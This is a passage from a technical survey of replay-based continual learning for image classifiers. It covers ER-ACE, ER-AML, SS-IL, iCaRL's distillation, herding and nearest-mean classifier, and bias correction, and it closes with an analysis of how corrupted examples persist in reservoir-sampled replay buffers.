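With 200 classes and eight replayed images per step, random class-balanced draws replayed each class about every 25 steps on average, but the longest gap in 3,000 steps was 263. Dai and colleagues instead shuffled the classes and replayed every class once before shuffling again, which cut the longest gap to 49. This raised ER-ACE's final accuracy by 0.72 to 1.67 points in their main experiments. When they measured the bias, longer gaps went with larger falls in it, but the main experiments used a final layer without biases, so this doesn't directly explain the gain in accuracy.

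Because so much depends on the stored images, the choice of which ones to keep may also matter. In *Leveraging Complementary Embeddings for Replay Selection in Continual Learning with Small Buffers*, Yanowsky and Weinshall (2026) choose images that are representative in two sets of features, one from the classifier and one from a network trained without labels. They report that using both sets gave higher accuracy than using either alone for three replay methods, including ER-ACE, and that the gains were largest with small buffers. Chaudhry and colleagues saw little benefit from careful selection, but their model did not have to separate classes from different tasks.

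### Batches that contain one class

ER-ACE behaves very differently when every image in the incoming batch belongs to the same class. If that is class 3, the sum in the loss has a single term:

ℓ = −log( exp(z₃) / exp(z₃) ) = −log 1 = 0.

Whatever the score is, p₃ = 1, so the loss and its gradient, p₃ − 1, are both zero. The batch changes no weights at that step, and the network can learn from its images only after they enter the buffer. The same happens whenever the incoming batch contains a single image.

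Single-class batches are rare on the usual benchmarks. When two classes are equally common, the chance that a batch of ten contains only one of them is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. But in many natural streams, only one thing appears at a time, so single-class batches are normal.

With a moderate buffer, ER-ACE outperforms experience replay even when it learns almost entirely from the buffer. Caccia and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 streams with an average of one to five classes per incoming batch and 20 stored images per class. With one class per batch, ER-ACE reached 32.8% accuracy and experience replay 23.1%. With five, they reached 44.5% and 34.4%. ER-ACE's lead stayed at around ten points throughout this range.

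ER-ACE can fail when the buffer is very small. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, Erden (2026) used handwritten digits in blocks of five images of the same digit, cycling through the ten digits 20 times. The buffer held eight images, too few for one of each digit. ER-ACE ended at 37.8% accuracy and experience replay at 72.7%. When a digit returned, ER-ACE still had 88% of the accuracy it had reached after last training on that digit, compared with 58% for experience replay. ER-ACE forgot less between blocks of the same digit, but it learned too little from each block. Increasing the buffer to 80 images raised ER-ACE's final accuracy to 82.5%.

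Erden attributes the low score to a mismatch between the method and the stream, and a second experiment is consistent with this. When all the blocks of a digit came one after another and the digit never returned, ER-ACE reached 35.0% and experience replay 21.7%. Experience replay had done well on the repeating stream partly because it could relearn each digit from the new images.

Implementations also differ in how they treat classes that have not appeared yet. Erden and Dai et al. describe a version that excludes only old classes missing from the batch, so future classes still compete if the final layer already has outputs for them. Until every class has appeared, a batch with one class then has a small but nonzero loss, which lowers the scores of future classes. In either version, an old class loses its protection for a step if its label appears in the batch, whether because the class has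 returned in the stream or because an example is mislabeled.

### ER-AML and masking the replay loss

Caccia and colleagues first developed the idea in a related method, ER-AML (experience replay with asymmetric metric learning). It replaces the cross-entropy loss on new images with a loss on the distances between image features. For each new image, this loss pulls its features towards those of another image of the same class (the positive) and pushes them away from those of an image of a different class (the negative). ER-AML takes negatives only from classes in the incoming batch. Replayed images still use a cross-entropy loss over all classes.

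This made the explanation easy to test, because the negatives could come from all classes instead, with everything else unchanged. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 20 stored images per class.

| | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 26.7 | 47.1 |
| ER-AML, negatives from all classes | 28.5 | 56.7 |
| ER-AML, negatives from incoming classes | 41.9 | 33.6 |

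Changing the type of loss made little difference to accuracy, while restricting the negatives added 13.4 points. This is the paper's best evidence that comparing new images with old classes causes the harm. The evidence on average drift is weaker. In a variant of ER-AML with a different distance loss, stored images drifted by an average of 0.025 during the second task, compared with 0.030 and 0.032 for the two alternatives, with margins of error of at least 0.006. If drift is the explanation, the peak at the start of a task must matter more than the average.

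SS-IL (separated softmax for incremental learning) restricts the replay loss as well, so that it compares old classes only with each other. No part of the loss then compares a new class with an old one. Adding 5 to the score of every old class would leave both losses unchanged, but it could change the network's prediction for any image. Suppose an image of class 3 gets scores of 4 and 1 for old classes 1 and 2, and 3 and 0 for new classes 3 and 4. Class 3 scores higher than class 4, so the loss on the new data is small, but the network still predicts class 1.

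On CIFAR-10, Caccia and colleagues found that SS-IL did worse than random guessing on images from the current task. ER-ACE avoids this because new images in the buffer compete with old classes. This flaw lowers final accuracy less in a long sequence of tasks, because the current task is only one of many.

SS-IL was meant to correct the imbalance between new and old classes, and Caccia and colleagues used it to check whether imbalance explained the problem. They increased the replay batch from 0 images in the first task to 40 in the fifth, so that each class appeared equally often on average. With 20 stored images per class, SS-IL still reached 30.3%, compared with 21.0% for experience replay. With 100 per class, the gap was 1.3 points. Imbalance therefore doesn't fully explain the problem when the buffer is small. Caccia and colleagues attribute SS-IL's advantage to reduced drift, though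 the test doesn't rule out other causes, such as overfitting from repeatedly replaying the same few images.

### Accuracy and computation

The main experiments were class-incremental and single-pass, and each training step used ten new and ten replayed images. The reported memory use implies that buffer sizes are per class, so "100" means 1,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for a dataset with 100 classes. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images.

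| Images stored per class | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 19.7 | 26.7 | 38.7 |
| ER-ACE | 35.6 | 42.6 | 52.2 |
| Experience replay with augmentation | 28.4 | 40.3 | 49.4 |
| ER-ACE with augmentation | 35.1 | 43.4 | 53.7 |
| ER-AML with augmentation | 36.4 | 47.7 | 55.7 |
| DER++ with augmentation | 31.8 | 39.3 | 52.3 |

A network that classified only the last two classes correctly would score 20%, so plain experience replay with five images per class retained almost nothing. ER-ACE scored 13.5 to 16 points higher without augmentation but only 3 to 7 points higher with it, because augmentation helped experience replay a great deal and ER-ACE very little. This is likely because augmentation and ER-ACE both reduce overfitting to the buffer. Caccia and colleagues found that under ER-ACE, the features of stored images stayed closer to those of unseen images from the same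 class, especially for the earliest tasks.

These are the best results, with or without augmentation, on longer sequences of 20 tasks with five classes each. All the replay methods stored 100 images per class.

| | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| SS-IL | 25.0 | 23.5 |
| ER-ACE | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| ER-AML | 24.3 | 19.3 |
| Shuffled data, one pass | 19.8 | 16.7 |
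| Shuffled data, equal computation | 28.3 | 25.0 |

With a memory of 10,000 images, ER-ACE came within two or three points of a network trained on shuffled data with the same amount of computation. That memory is a fifth the size of the CIFAR-100 training set, so the result doesn't show how ER-ACE performs with small memories.

Caccia and colleagues claim that ER-ACE has an average relative gain of 36% in accuracy over experience replay. The eight comparisons in these two tables give a similar average of 34%, but that average depends heavily on the runs without augmentation, where the gains on CIFAR-10 were 81%, 60% and 35%. When each method uses whichever setting suits it better, as in the longer sequences, five comparisons remain, with an average gain of about 19%. ER-ACE does improve accuracy, but the 36% figure overstates the gain over well-configured experience replay.

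ER-ACE achieves this at almost no extra cost. The table gives the total computation on CIFAR-100, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| Experience replay | 17 |
| ER-ACE | 17 |
| SS-IL | 19 |
| DER++ | 25 |
| ER-AML | 28 |
| MIR | 41 |
| iCaRL | 294 |

MIR (maximally interfered retrieval) searches the buffer for the images that the new batch would harm most. ER-AML sometimes has to process extra stored images to find a positive. iCaRL has to process the whole buffer before it can classify anything, and the experimenters tested every model after every ten batches, so the figure for iCaRL would be much lower if it had to classify images less often.

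More computation can increase accuracy. GDumb, which trains a network on the buffer after the stream ends, reached 61.3% on CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class, compared with 53.7% for ER-ACE. However, it used about 50 times as much computation and produced no usable model until the end.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few independent studies have compared ER-ACE with plain experience replay, and Erden's small-buffer experiment shows that either method can perform better. *Efficient Online Continual Learning in Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2025) tested the replay methods DER++, PCR and CoPE on data from sensors that record people's movements. None outperformed ER-ACE, so the paper left them out of its main comparison. This suggests that ER-ACE works on data other than photographs, although the paper did not compare it with plain experience replay.

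Kazanskii's results look much less favourable, but they don't count against the published method because the setup that Kazanskii describes is different. The method labelled ER-ACE and plain experience replay had almost the same forgetting on handwritten digits (32.70 and 32.69 points) and on Tiny ImageNet (56.73 and 56.85). The described setup excludes classes the network has not yet seen, but leaves old classes in competition with the new images. In the worked example above, classes 1 and 2 would still have gradients of 0.61 and 0.22, the same as under experience replay.

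## iCaRL: exemplars, distillation and the nearest class mean

ER-ACE changes the loss on new images but still classifies with the network's final layer. iCaRL, an older method, changes more of the procedure. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) designed it for class-incremental learning in which all the training images of a new class arrive together, so the network can make many passes through them. For each class, iCaRL keeps a ranked list of old images, known as exemplars. It also uses distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the outputs of an earlier network. At test time, it does not use the final layer and instead assigns an image to the class whose exemplars' average features are closest to the image's own.

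### The training cycle

As before, the network turns an image x into features f(x), and the final layer holds a vector w for each class. iCaRL scales all feature vectors to length 1. The output for class c is

g_c(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_c · f(x))),

which lies between 0 and 1. Each class has a separate yes-or-no output, so the outputs need not add up to 1.

When the data for new classes arrives, the program does the following:

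1. Join the new images and all stored exemplars into one training set.
2. Run the current network on every image in this set, before changing any weights, and record its outputs for the old classes.
3. Train the network on the joined set, with the labels as targets for the new classes and the recorded outputs as targets for the old ones.
4. Divide the memory size K by the number of classes seen so far, t, and shorten every old exemplar list to m = K/t images.
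5. Choose m exemplars for each new class, using the updated features, and discard the rest of the new data.

Unlike experience replay and ER-ACE, iCaRL needs task boundaries, because it records outputs and rebuilds its memory only there.

A memory of 2,000 images holds 200 exemplars per class after ten classes, 100 after 20 and 20 after 100. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the share of each class kept in memory falls from 40% to 4%. Fixing the number of exemplars per class instead would make the memory grow in proportion to the number of classes, which *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) considers impractical for real systems.

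### Targets from the old network

For one image x, the loss is

ℓ = − Σ over new classes [ t_c log g_c(x) + (1 − t_c) log(1 − g_c(x)) ]
  − Σ over old classes [ q_c log g_c(x) + (1 − q_c) log(1 − g_c(x)) ].

Here t_c is 1 if c is the image's label and 0 otherwise, and q_c is the old network's output for class c from step 2. The first sum is the classification term and the second is the distillation term. Both apply to every image, new or stored.

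Suppose cats and dogs are old classes and trucks and ships are new. The table compares made-up example targets under iCaRL with those under plain replay.

| | Cat (old) | Dog (old) | Truck (new) | Ship (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cat, plain replay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stored cat, iCaRL | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| New truck, plain replay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New truck, iCaRL | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |

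Under iCaRL, the stored cat's targets for cat and dog are the old network's outputs, 0.7 and 0.4. Changing its stored label to "dog" would not change the loss, because those two targets don't depend on the label and either label gives targets of 0 for the new classes, truck and ship. The label did affect the loss earlier, when cat was a new class and its target was 1. It still determines which class mean the image is counted in, so a wrong label can shift a class mean. Any mistake in the old network's outputs becomes a target for the new network.

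The gradient of this loss with respect to the score w_c · f(x) is g_c(x) minus the target. At the first training step the network has not yet changed, so g_c(x) equals q_c for every old class and the distillation gradient is zero. Training on a new truck image therefore does not immediately lower the scores of old classes, whereas under experience replay it would. ER-ACE has the same advantage, but it does not restrict how new images change the old scores later. In iCaRL, the distillation gradient grows as an old output moves away from its recorded value, which pushes the output back toward that value. Some drift remains under both methods.

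iCaRL records the network's outputs again before every task, whereas dark experience replay keeps the outputs it first stored. If the cat output for a stored image falls from 0.7 to 0.6 during one task, iCaRL's target for the next task is 0.6, so small drops can accumulate over a long sequence of tasks.

### Herding

iCaRL chooses exemplars by a greedy procedure known as herding. Let μ be the average feature vector of all training images of a class. Having chosen p₁ to pₖ₋₁, the program picks as pₖ the image x that minimizes

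‖ μ − (f(p₁) + … + f(pₖ₋₁) + f(x)) / k ‖.

In other words, each new exemplar is the one that brings the average of the list closest to the class mean.

As an example, suppose a class has five images with two-dimensional features A = (1, 0), B = (1, 1), C = (2, 0), D = (−2, 1) and E = (−2, −2). Their mean is (0, 0). This example omits the scaling to length 1. A is closest to the mean, so it comes first. Adding B to A would give an average of (1, 0.5), which is 1.12 from the mean. The distance would be 1.50 with C, 0.71 with D and 1.12 with E, so D comes second. The table continues the list and compares it with a simpler rule that ranks the images by their own distance from the mean.

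| Exemplars | Herding | Distance of average from mean | Ranking by distance | Distance of average from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | A | 1.00 |
| 2 | A, D | 0.71 | A, B | 1.12 |
| 3 | A, D, C | 0.47 | A, B, C | 1.37 |
| 4 | A, D, C, E | 0.35 | A, B, C, D | 0.71 |

The simpler rule, which ranks images by distance from the mean, picks three images on the same side of the mean, and their average moves further from it as the list grows. Herding picks D second because D balances A. The literature does not always distinguish the two rules, and *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) uses the name "herding" for the ranking by distance.

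Each choice in herding depends only on the choices before it, so the first 20 images in a list of 200 are the same list herding would have produced if asked for 20. iCaRL can therefore shorten a list by deleting from the end. It could not rerun herding properly anyway, because by then it has discarded the rest of the class's images and can no longer compute the true mean.

### Classification by the nearest mean

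To classify an image, iCaRL runs all exemplars through the current network, averages their features within each class, and rescales each average to length 1 to get μ_c. It predicts the class with the smallest distance ‖f(x) − μ_c‖. Because all these vectors have length 1, this is the same as choosing the largest dot product μ_c · f(x). The classifier therefore has the same form as an ordinary final layer, but it recomputes the class vectors from the exemplars instead of learning them as weights.

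The difference matters when the features change. Suppose images of class 1 have features near (1, 0) and images of class 2 near (0, 1), and the final layer has w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Training on a new task then rotates all features by a quarter turn, so class 1 moves to (0, 1) and class 2 to (−1, 0). If the final layer doesn't change, an image of class 1 now scores about 0 for class 1 and about 1 for class 2, so the network misclassifies it. The exemplars' features rotate too, so their averages move to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the nearest mean still gives the correct class.

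In practice the final layer also continues to train, so it can partly adapt as the features change. The nearest-mean rule works only if the exemplars' features move in the same way as those of unseen images from the class, and it cannot separate two classes whose features have merged.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-100 for 70 epochs per step, with a memory of 2,000 images, adding 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes at each step. They repeated each experiment with ten class orders. Their main measure, average incremental accuracy, is the average of the network's accuracy after every step on all classes seen so far. It is usually higher than final accuracy because the early tests involve fewer classes.

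With ten classes per step, iCaRL averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 44.4% for a network that used distillation but no exemplars. The methods also differed in their errors. A network without any protection against forgetting assigned every image to one of the last ten classes. Distillation alone still favoured recent classes, and a network with frozen features favoured the first ones. iCaRL's errors were spread fairly evenly across the classes.

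The iCaRL paper also tested the method on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. It added 100 classes per step with a memory of 20,000 images, and counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top five. It published these results as curves, so *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) estimated the values from the plots.

| Classes seen | 100 | 200 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
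|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 90.0 | 83.0 | 63.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| Distillation without exemplars | 90.0 | 77.0 | 52.5 | 43.0 | 39.0 |

Training on all classes together gave about 89% accuracy, so iCaRL lost half of that over ten steps. Its advantage over distillation alone shrank to about five points by the end, when it had 20 exemplars per class.

### What each part contributes

Rebuffi and colleagues also removed parts of iCaRL one at a time. The table gives average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100. "Output layer" means that predictions came from the network's own outputs instead of the nearest mean. With neither the nearest mean nor distillation, the method is essentially plain replay over many epochs.

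| Classes per step | iCaRL | Output layer | No distillation | Neither | Distillation, no exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 36.6 | 57.6 | 57.0 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 50.9 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 59.3 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 44.4 |
| 20 | 67.2 | 65.6 | 63.2 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 61.5 | 64.5 |

Exemplars account for most of the gain when each step adds few classes. With two classes per step, plain replay was 45 points better than distillation alone, and iCaRL was no better than plain replay. With ten or more classes per step, iCaRL beat plain replay by six to seven points.

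With distillation, the nearest-mean rule added 20.4 points over the output layer with two classes per step, but only 0.4 with 50. Rebuffi and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, since smaller steps change the features more often and give a separate output layer more chances to fall behind. But the runs without distillation show the opposite trend, with the nearest-mean rule adding 0.6 points with two classes per step and 3.8 with 50. The large gap appeared only when the network used distillation, so something about distillation must have damaged the output layer.

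Distillation also reduces plasticity, according to a recent experiment. Subedi (2026), in *Uniform Herding*, built a variant of iCaRL and removed its distillation term. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, final accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, from 44.0% to 42.5%, while forgetting rose from 17.2 to 28.9 points. The identity that links final accuracy, learning accuracy and backward transfer implies that the network learned new tasks considerably better without distillation, with a learning accuracy of roughly 68%, compared with 59%. Some of that difference may reflect a stronger tendency to choose new classes, which raises accuracy on the newest task at the expense of the others. Either way, much of the reduction in forgetting with distillation came from lower initial accuracy on each task.

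### Bias in the output layer

In *Revisiting Distillation and Incremental Classifier Learning*, Javed and Shafait (2018) rebuilt iCaRL and proposed a different reason why the nearest mean works better than the trained output layer. They argue that the output layer is biased against some old classes and that this bias affects the nearest mean less.

One source of bias is that new classes have far more examples than old ones. In the last of ten steps on CIFAR-100, each new class has 500 images and each old class about 22. Distillation also adds bias. Javed and Shafait give the example of an animal classifier trained on whales and several land animals, and then on more land animals. The old network assigns almost no probability to "whale" for any of the new images, so nearly all the distillation targets for whale are close to zero. The new network learns to predict whales too rarely, even if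 its features still distinguish them well.

Javed and Shafait tested two remedies. The first was to raise the temperature, a number T that divides the scores before the network converts them into probabilities. For scores of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.61, 0.23 and 0.16 at T = 3. Higher temperatures therefore give unlikely classes larger targets. With two classes per step, Rebuffi and colleagues had found 57.0% for the nearest mean and 36.6% for the output layer. In the same case, Javed and Shafait obtained 57.8% and 58.2% at T = 3.

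This comparison changes more than the temperature, because their output layer uses probabilities that add up to 1, while the original has separate yes-or-no outputs. The second remedy is a cleaner test. They left T at 1, added up the targets each class received during training, and divided each class's predicted probability by its total, which raises the predictions for classes with small totals. If the total for whales is a third of the total for horses, a whale probability of 0.2 counts as much as a horse probability of 0.6. On CIFAR-100 with a memory of 500, the nearest mean was better than the output layer before this correction, but the difference was insignificant after it.

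They also used handwritten digits to isolate the effect of distillation. They trained one network on all ten digits, then trained a second without images of five of them, so that it could learn about those five only from the first network's outputs. At T = 2 the second network did poorly on the missing digits. Rescaling its predictions made it almost perfect on them, without reducing its accuracy on the others. The network had learned to distinguish digits it had never seen, but the bias had lowered its accuracy on them.

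*Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also found that, in the output layer of a network trained with iCaRL on CIFAR-100, recent classes had longer weight vectors and higher bias terms, which favours those classes whatever the image. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* measured how much such a layer can reduce accuracy. With 20 classes per step and 2,000 exemplars, a network trained with distillation ended at 40.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Retraining only the final layer on all the data raised this to 60.9%.

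That retraining is impossible in continual learning, so the paper proposed a correction called BiC (bias correction). It multiplies the scores of all new classes by one number and adds another, and it fits both numbers on a small balanced set of images held back from training. BiC reached 56.7%. On ImageNet, with the same number of exemplars, BiC ended at 73.2% and iCaRL at 44.0%. Not all of that gap comes from the correction, because BiC was already four points ahead on the first 100 classes, when there was nothing to correct. On CIFAR-100, the paper found that the two methods performed similarly. Still, the results show that class-incremental learning doesn't require a nearest-mean classifier, and that a corrected output layer can do much better on large problems.

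It is harder to accept Javed and Shafait's conclusion that iCaRL owes its success mainly to distillation on the exemplars. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, distillation raised accuracy by about four points with ten classes per step but slightly lowered it with two. Masana and colleagues also report that adding distillation to a method with exemplars can lower accuracy, and that training on new data and exemplars alone beats more complex methods in several settings. A raised temperature does not always remove the bias either. Subedi used distillation at T = 2, and switching from the nearest mean to the output layer still lowered final accuracy by 10.5 points and raised forgetting by 30.4.

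### Herding against random selection

Javed and Shafait also replaced herding with a random choice of exemplars, adding ten classes of CIFAR-100 per step and leaving everything else unchanged. They found no significant difference. Their explanation is that herding chooses exemplars whose mean matches the class mean in the current features, but later training changes those features, so the two means may no longer match.

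Simple statistics also suggest that herding can improve only a little on random selection. The average of m random images typically misses the class mean by about 1/√m of the spread of the class, which is about 22% with 20 exemplars and about 5% with 200 out of 500 images.

Rebuffi and colleagues had defended herding with a different test. They classified images with the true class means, recomputed from all the training data, and compared the results with those from exemplar means. The true means were better by 2.3 points with two classes per step, 0.4 with ten and 0.1 with 50. This shows that herding's averages were good enough, but not that random averages would have been worse.

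Later studies mostly found a small advantage for herding over random selection. *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (2020) found that herding helped most of the algorithms tested, by varying amounts. Masana and colleagues found it better than random selection on long task sequences but not on short ones. Subedi's variant repeats the herding of every old class after each task, which avoids relying on outdated features but requires storing up to three times as many images. Random selection lowered this variant's accuracy by 2.4 points, but Subedi does not consider the gap reliable because it comes from only three runs.

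How the memory is divided among classes can matter more than which images represent them. *CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of filling a buffer of 100 images on task-incremental CIFAR-100. When some classes were much more common than others, uniform random selection gave 44.7% accuracy. Selecting at random but giving each class an equal share, as iCaRL's published rule prescribes, gave 52.9%. The full CARES method, which also chooses images that cover each class well, added only two more percentage points.

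### iCaRL as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still widely use iCaRL as a baseline, but newer methods usually beat it. Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Temporal Imbalance of Positive and Negative Supervision in Class-Incremental Learning*, tested five methods with 20 exemplars per class. The table shows percent accuracy after the last task, averaged over five runs. "Expandable DER" is a 2021 method that adds a new feature extractor for each task and freezes the old ones. It is unrelated to dark experience replay.

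| | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-100, 10 tasks | ImageNet-100, 20 tasks | Food101, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 45.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 17.6 | 50.1 |
| FOSTER | 49.3 | 47.3 | 20.9 | 15.3 | 52.6 |
| MEMO | 51.7 | 48.9 | 35.0 | 22.8 | 54.8 |
| Expandable DER | 50.8 | 50.3 | 40.3 | 25.8 | 61.4 |
| TagFex | 56.0 | 51.5 | 41.7 | 31.4 | 66.7 |

iCaRL came last on CIFAR-100 and Food101 and beat only FOSTER on ImageNet-100. MEMO, expandable DER and TagFex all enlarge the network as tasks arrive, so an equal number of exemplars doesn't mean equal memory. If iCaRL could use the same space for more exemplars, some of these gaps would probably narrow.

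Ma and Zhu also trained each method with a modified loss. It reduces the downward pressure from other classes' images on classes that have gone a long time without many images of their own. This pressure has had the most time to build up on classes from the first task. The modified loss raised iCaRL's final accuracy on ImageNet-100, split into ten tasks, from 24.4% to 32.8%. Since iCaRL predicts from exemplar means, the gain must have come from better features. The nearest-mean rule protects against a biased output layer, but the features can also favour recent classes.

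iCaRL still compares well with simple replay when the network can train for many epochs. In Subedi's experiment, with 2,000 exemplars and 70 epochs per task, iCaRL ended at 42.3% with 24.9 points of forgetting. A randomly filled buffer with ordinary output-layer predictions ended at 28.6% with 55.9 points of forgetting. The iCaRL variant that repeats the herding reached 44.0%, but it stores more images.

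Single-pass training gives a much less favourable result. The table shows average class-incremental accuracy from Shanbhag and colleagues.

| | CIFAR-10, 200 images | CIFAR-10, 2,000 images | CIFAR-100, 200 images | CIFAR-100, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 32.6 | 49.3 | 11.7 | 20.8 |
| iCaRL | 38.7 | 39.6 | 11.2 | 12.3 |

A memory ten times larger improved experience replay by 17 points on CIFAR-10 but iCaRL by only one. Their different losses may explain this. Experience replay keeps training on the correct labels of stored images, so it can continue learning an old class long after the class has left the stream. iCaRL trains the network to match the old network's outputs on stored images. If one pass was too short to learn the class properly, those outputs are poor targets, and more exemplars only make the new network reproduce them more faithfully. Shanbhag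 and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Large pretrained networks have also raised the accuracy expected of these methods. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) tested iCaRL and three newer replay methods with the same pretrained image model and 20 exemplars per class. FOSTER was the best of the four on CIFAR-100, with an average accuracy of 89.9%, while the paper's own method reached 94.3%. Like iCaRL, that method classifies by comparing features with stored reference points, but it uses about 18 points per class instead of a single mean.

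## How corrupted examples pass through the memory, the loss and the classifier

A corrupted example changes the network when it arrives, and if the program stores it, it changes the network again when it is replayed in later training steps, perhaps long after the attacker has left. How far the damage spreads depends on the storage rule, the loss and how the model chooses a class, so the same bad data affects experience replay, ER-ACE and iCaRL differently. Much of this follows directly from the published algorithms. The numerical examples below are derived from those algorithms using invented scores and features, and are not measurements of real attacks.

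### Four points of entry

An attacker may have one or more of these powers:

- altering incoming images, for example by projected gradient descent, while their labels stay correct
- altering incoming labels, while the images stay the same
- altering stored examples, either the images or their labels, after the program has saved them
- controlling which stored examples the program replays.

Anyone who supplies or labels data may have the first two powers. Altering stored examples requires access to the learner's memory, and controlling replay usually requires access to the program.

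| | Experience replay | ER-ACE | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming images | Change the gradient and may enter the buffer | The same, but with no direct push on old class vectors | Also change the distillation targets and the class mean |
| Incoming labels | Give wrong targets | Give wrong targets and can expose old classes | Give wrong targets and put images in the wrong exemplar list |
| Stored examples | Give wrong targets at each replay | The same | Shift the class means |
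| Choice of replay | Decides which old classes get rehearsal | Also decides which old and new classes the network compares | Little effect, because every exemplar takes part in every epoch |

An attacker who controls replay can, unusually, do harm while every image and label is correct, so inspecting the buffer would reveal nothing wrong. Suppose the attacker stops the program from ever drawing images of class 1 from the buffer. Under experience replay, new images keep lowering the score of class 1 and no replayed image raises it. ER-ACE shields class 1 from the new images, but replayed images of other classes still lower its score. Dai and colleagues described this pressure on absent classes.

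### How long bad items stay in a reservoir

Suppose reservoir sampling fills a 500-slot buffer from a stream whose first 10,000 items include 500 bad ones. Each item is in the buffer at that point with probability 500/10,000, so the buffer holds 25 bad items on average. If the rest of the stream is clean, the average falls to 5 by the time the stream reaches 50,000 items in total, and the chance that no bad items are left is under 1%.

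As later tasks arrive, the number of bad items in memory falls, but their share of their own class stays about the same, because reservoir sampling discards clean images from the first task at the same rate as bad ones. In the usual five-task version of CIFAR-10, the first 10,000 images are the two classes of the first task, with 5,000 images each. If the 500 bad items are all mislabelled images of one class, they make up 10% of that class in the stream. They are about 25 of the 250 stored images of the class after the first task, and about 5 of 50 at the end of the stream, which is still 10%.

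The few bad items that enter the buffer also influence the network far more than the rest. If each step replays ten items, a stored item is replayed about once every 50 steps. If each step also takes in ten new images, as in the setting Caccia and colleagues used, an item that is in the buffer at stream position 10,000 is replayed about 32 more times on average before position 50,000, allowing for the chance that a later item overwrites it. Most of the other 475 bad items affect the network only once, when they arrive.

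The timing of the bad items affects how often they are replayed in total, but not their final count. When b of the first n items in the stream are bad, the program replays an average of 10b/n bad items per step. Adding this up over the stream gives the following totals for 500 bad items.

| When the bad items arrive | Bad replays by item 50,000 | Bad items left in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| As the first 500 items | about 2,800 | 5 |
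| Evenly among the first 10,000 | about 1,300 | 5 |
| As items 9,501 to 10,000 | about 820 | 5 |

Someone auditing the final buffer could not distinguish these three cases, even though the network trained on bad stored items more than three times as often in the first case as in the last.

### Streams chosen in response to the sample

These averages hold even when the attacker can see the buffer and so can wait for a good moment, or send a replacement whenever the program overwrites a bad item. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, studied this as a game in which the attacker sees the whole sample before choosing each new item. They proved that for any fixed type of item, such as "bad", watching the sample does not change the expected relation between what the attacker sends and what the buffer holds.

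The proof follows a scaled count. Let M be the number of slots, and let b be the number of bad items in a full buffer just before item i arrives. If item i is bad, b rises by one with probability (M − b)/i, because the program has to store the item and overwrite a clean one. If item i is clean, b falls by one with probability b/i. Multiply the number of bad items in the buffer by the number of items seen so far and divide by M. On average, this scaled count then rises by exactly 1 when the attacker sends a bad item and stays the same otherwise. After n items it follows that

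expected bad items in the buffer = (M/n) × expected bad items sent,

whatever strategy the attacker follows. To have 25 bad items in the buffer after 50,000, the attacker must send 2,500 on average, with or without a view of the memory.

The actual number can differ from the average. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that the share of bad items in the buffer is within ε of their share in the stream, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

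M ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ).

For 500 slots and a probability of 95%, ε is about 0.12. If 5% of the items in the stream are bad, they could therefore fill up to 17% of the buffer without violating the guarantee. When the attacker fixes the stream in advance, the bad share of the buffer typically differs from that of the stream by only about one percentage point, much less than the guarantee allows for an adaptive attacker.

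Keeping many types of item in proportion at once takes more slots, because the logarithm of the number of types is added to ln(2/δ). By this formula, keeping each of ten classes within ten percentage points of its share of the stream takes about 1,200 slots. This guarantee covers only the end of the stream, but a replay method uses its buffer at every step. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove a second version that covers every step, and the number of extra slots it needs grows extremely slowly with the length of the stream.

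They also describe an attack that defeats reservoir sampling when there are too many types to protect. The attacker sends numbers between 0 and 1, starting with 0.5. If the program stores a number, the next one is halfway between it and the top of the current range. If the program discards it, the next one is halfway between it and the bottom. For example, if the program stores 0.5 and discards 0.75, the attacker sends 0.625. Each new number is then larger than everything the program has ever stored and smaller than everything it has discarded on arrival. In a stream of 50,000 items, a reservoir of 500 slots stores about 2,800 items in total, including those it later overwrites. The final buffer therefore contains only numbers from roughly the smallest 6% of the stream.

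Ben-Eliezer and Yogev regard this attack as mainly theoretical because repeated halving needs extremely long numbers. An uncompressed CIFAR image has room for long numbers, since it contains 24,576 bits, but most of the halvings would change the image too little to affect training. The attacker would also have to supply the entire stream. A more realistic concern is that an attacker could leave a class with its fair number of slots and still try to fill them with unusual examples, because the guarantee covers each class's share of the memory but not which images represent it.

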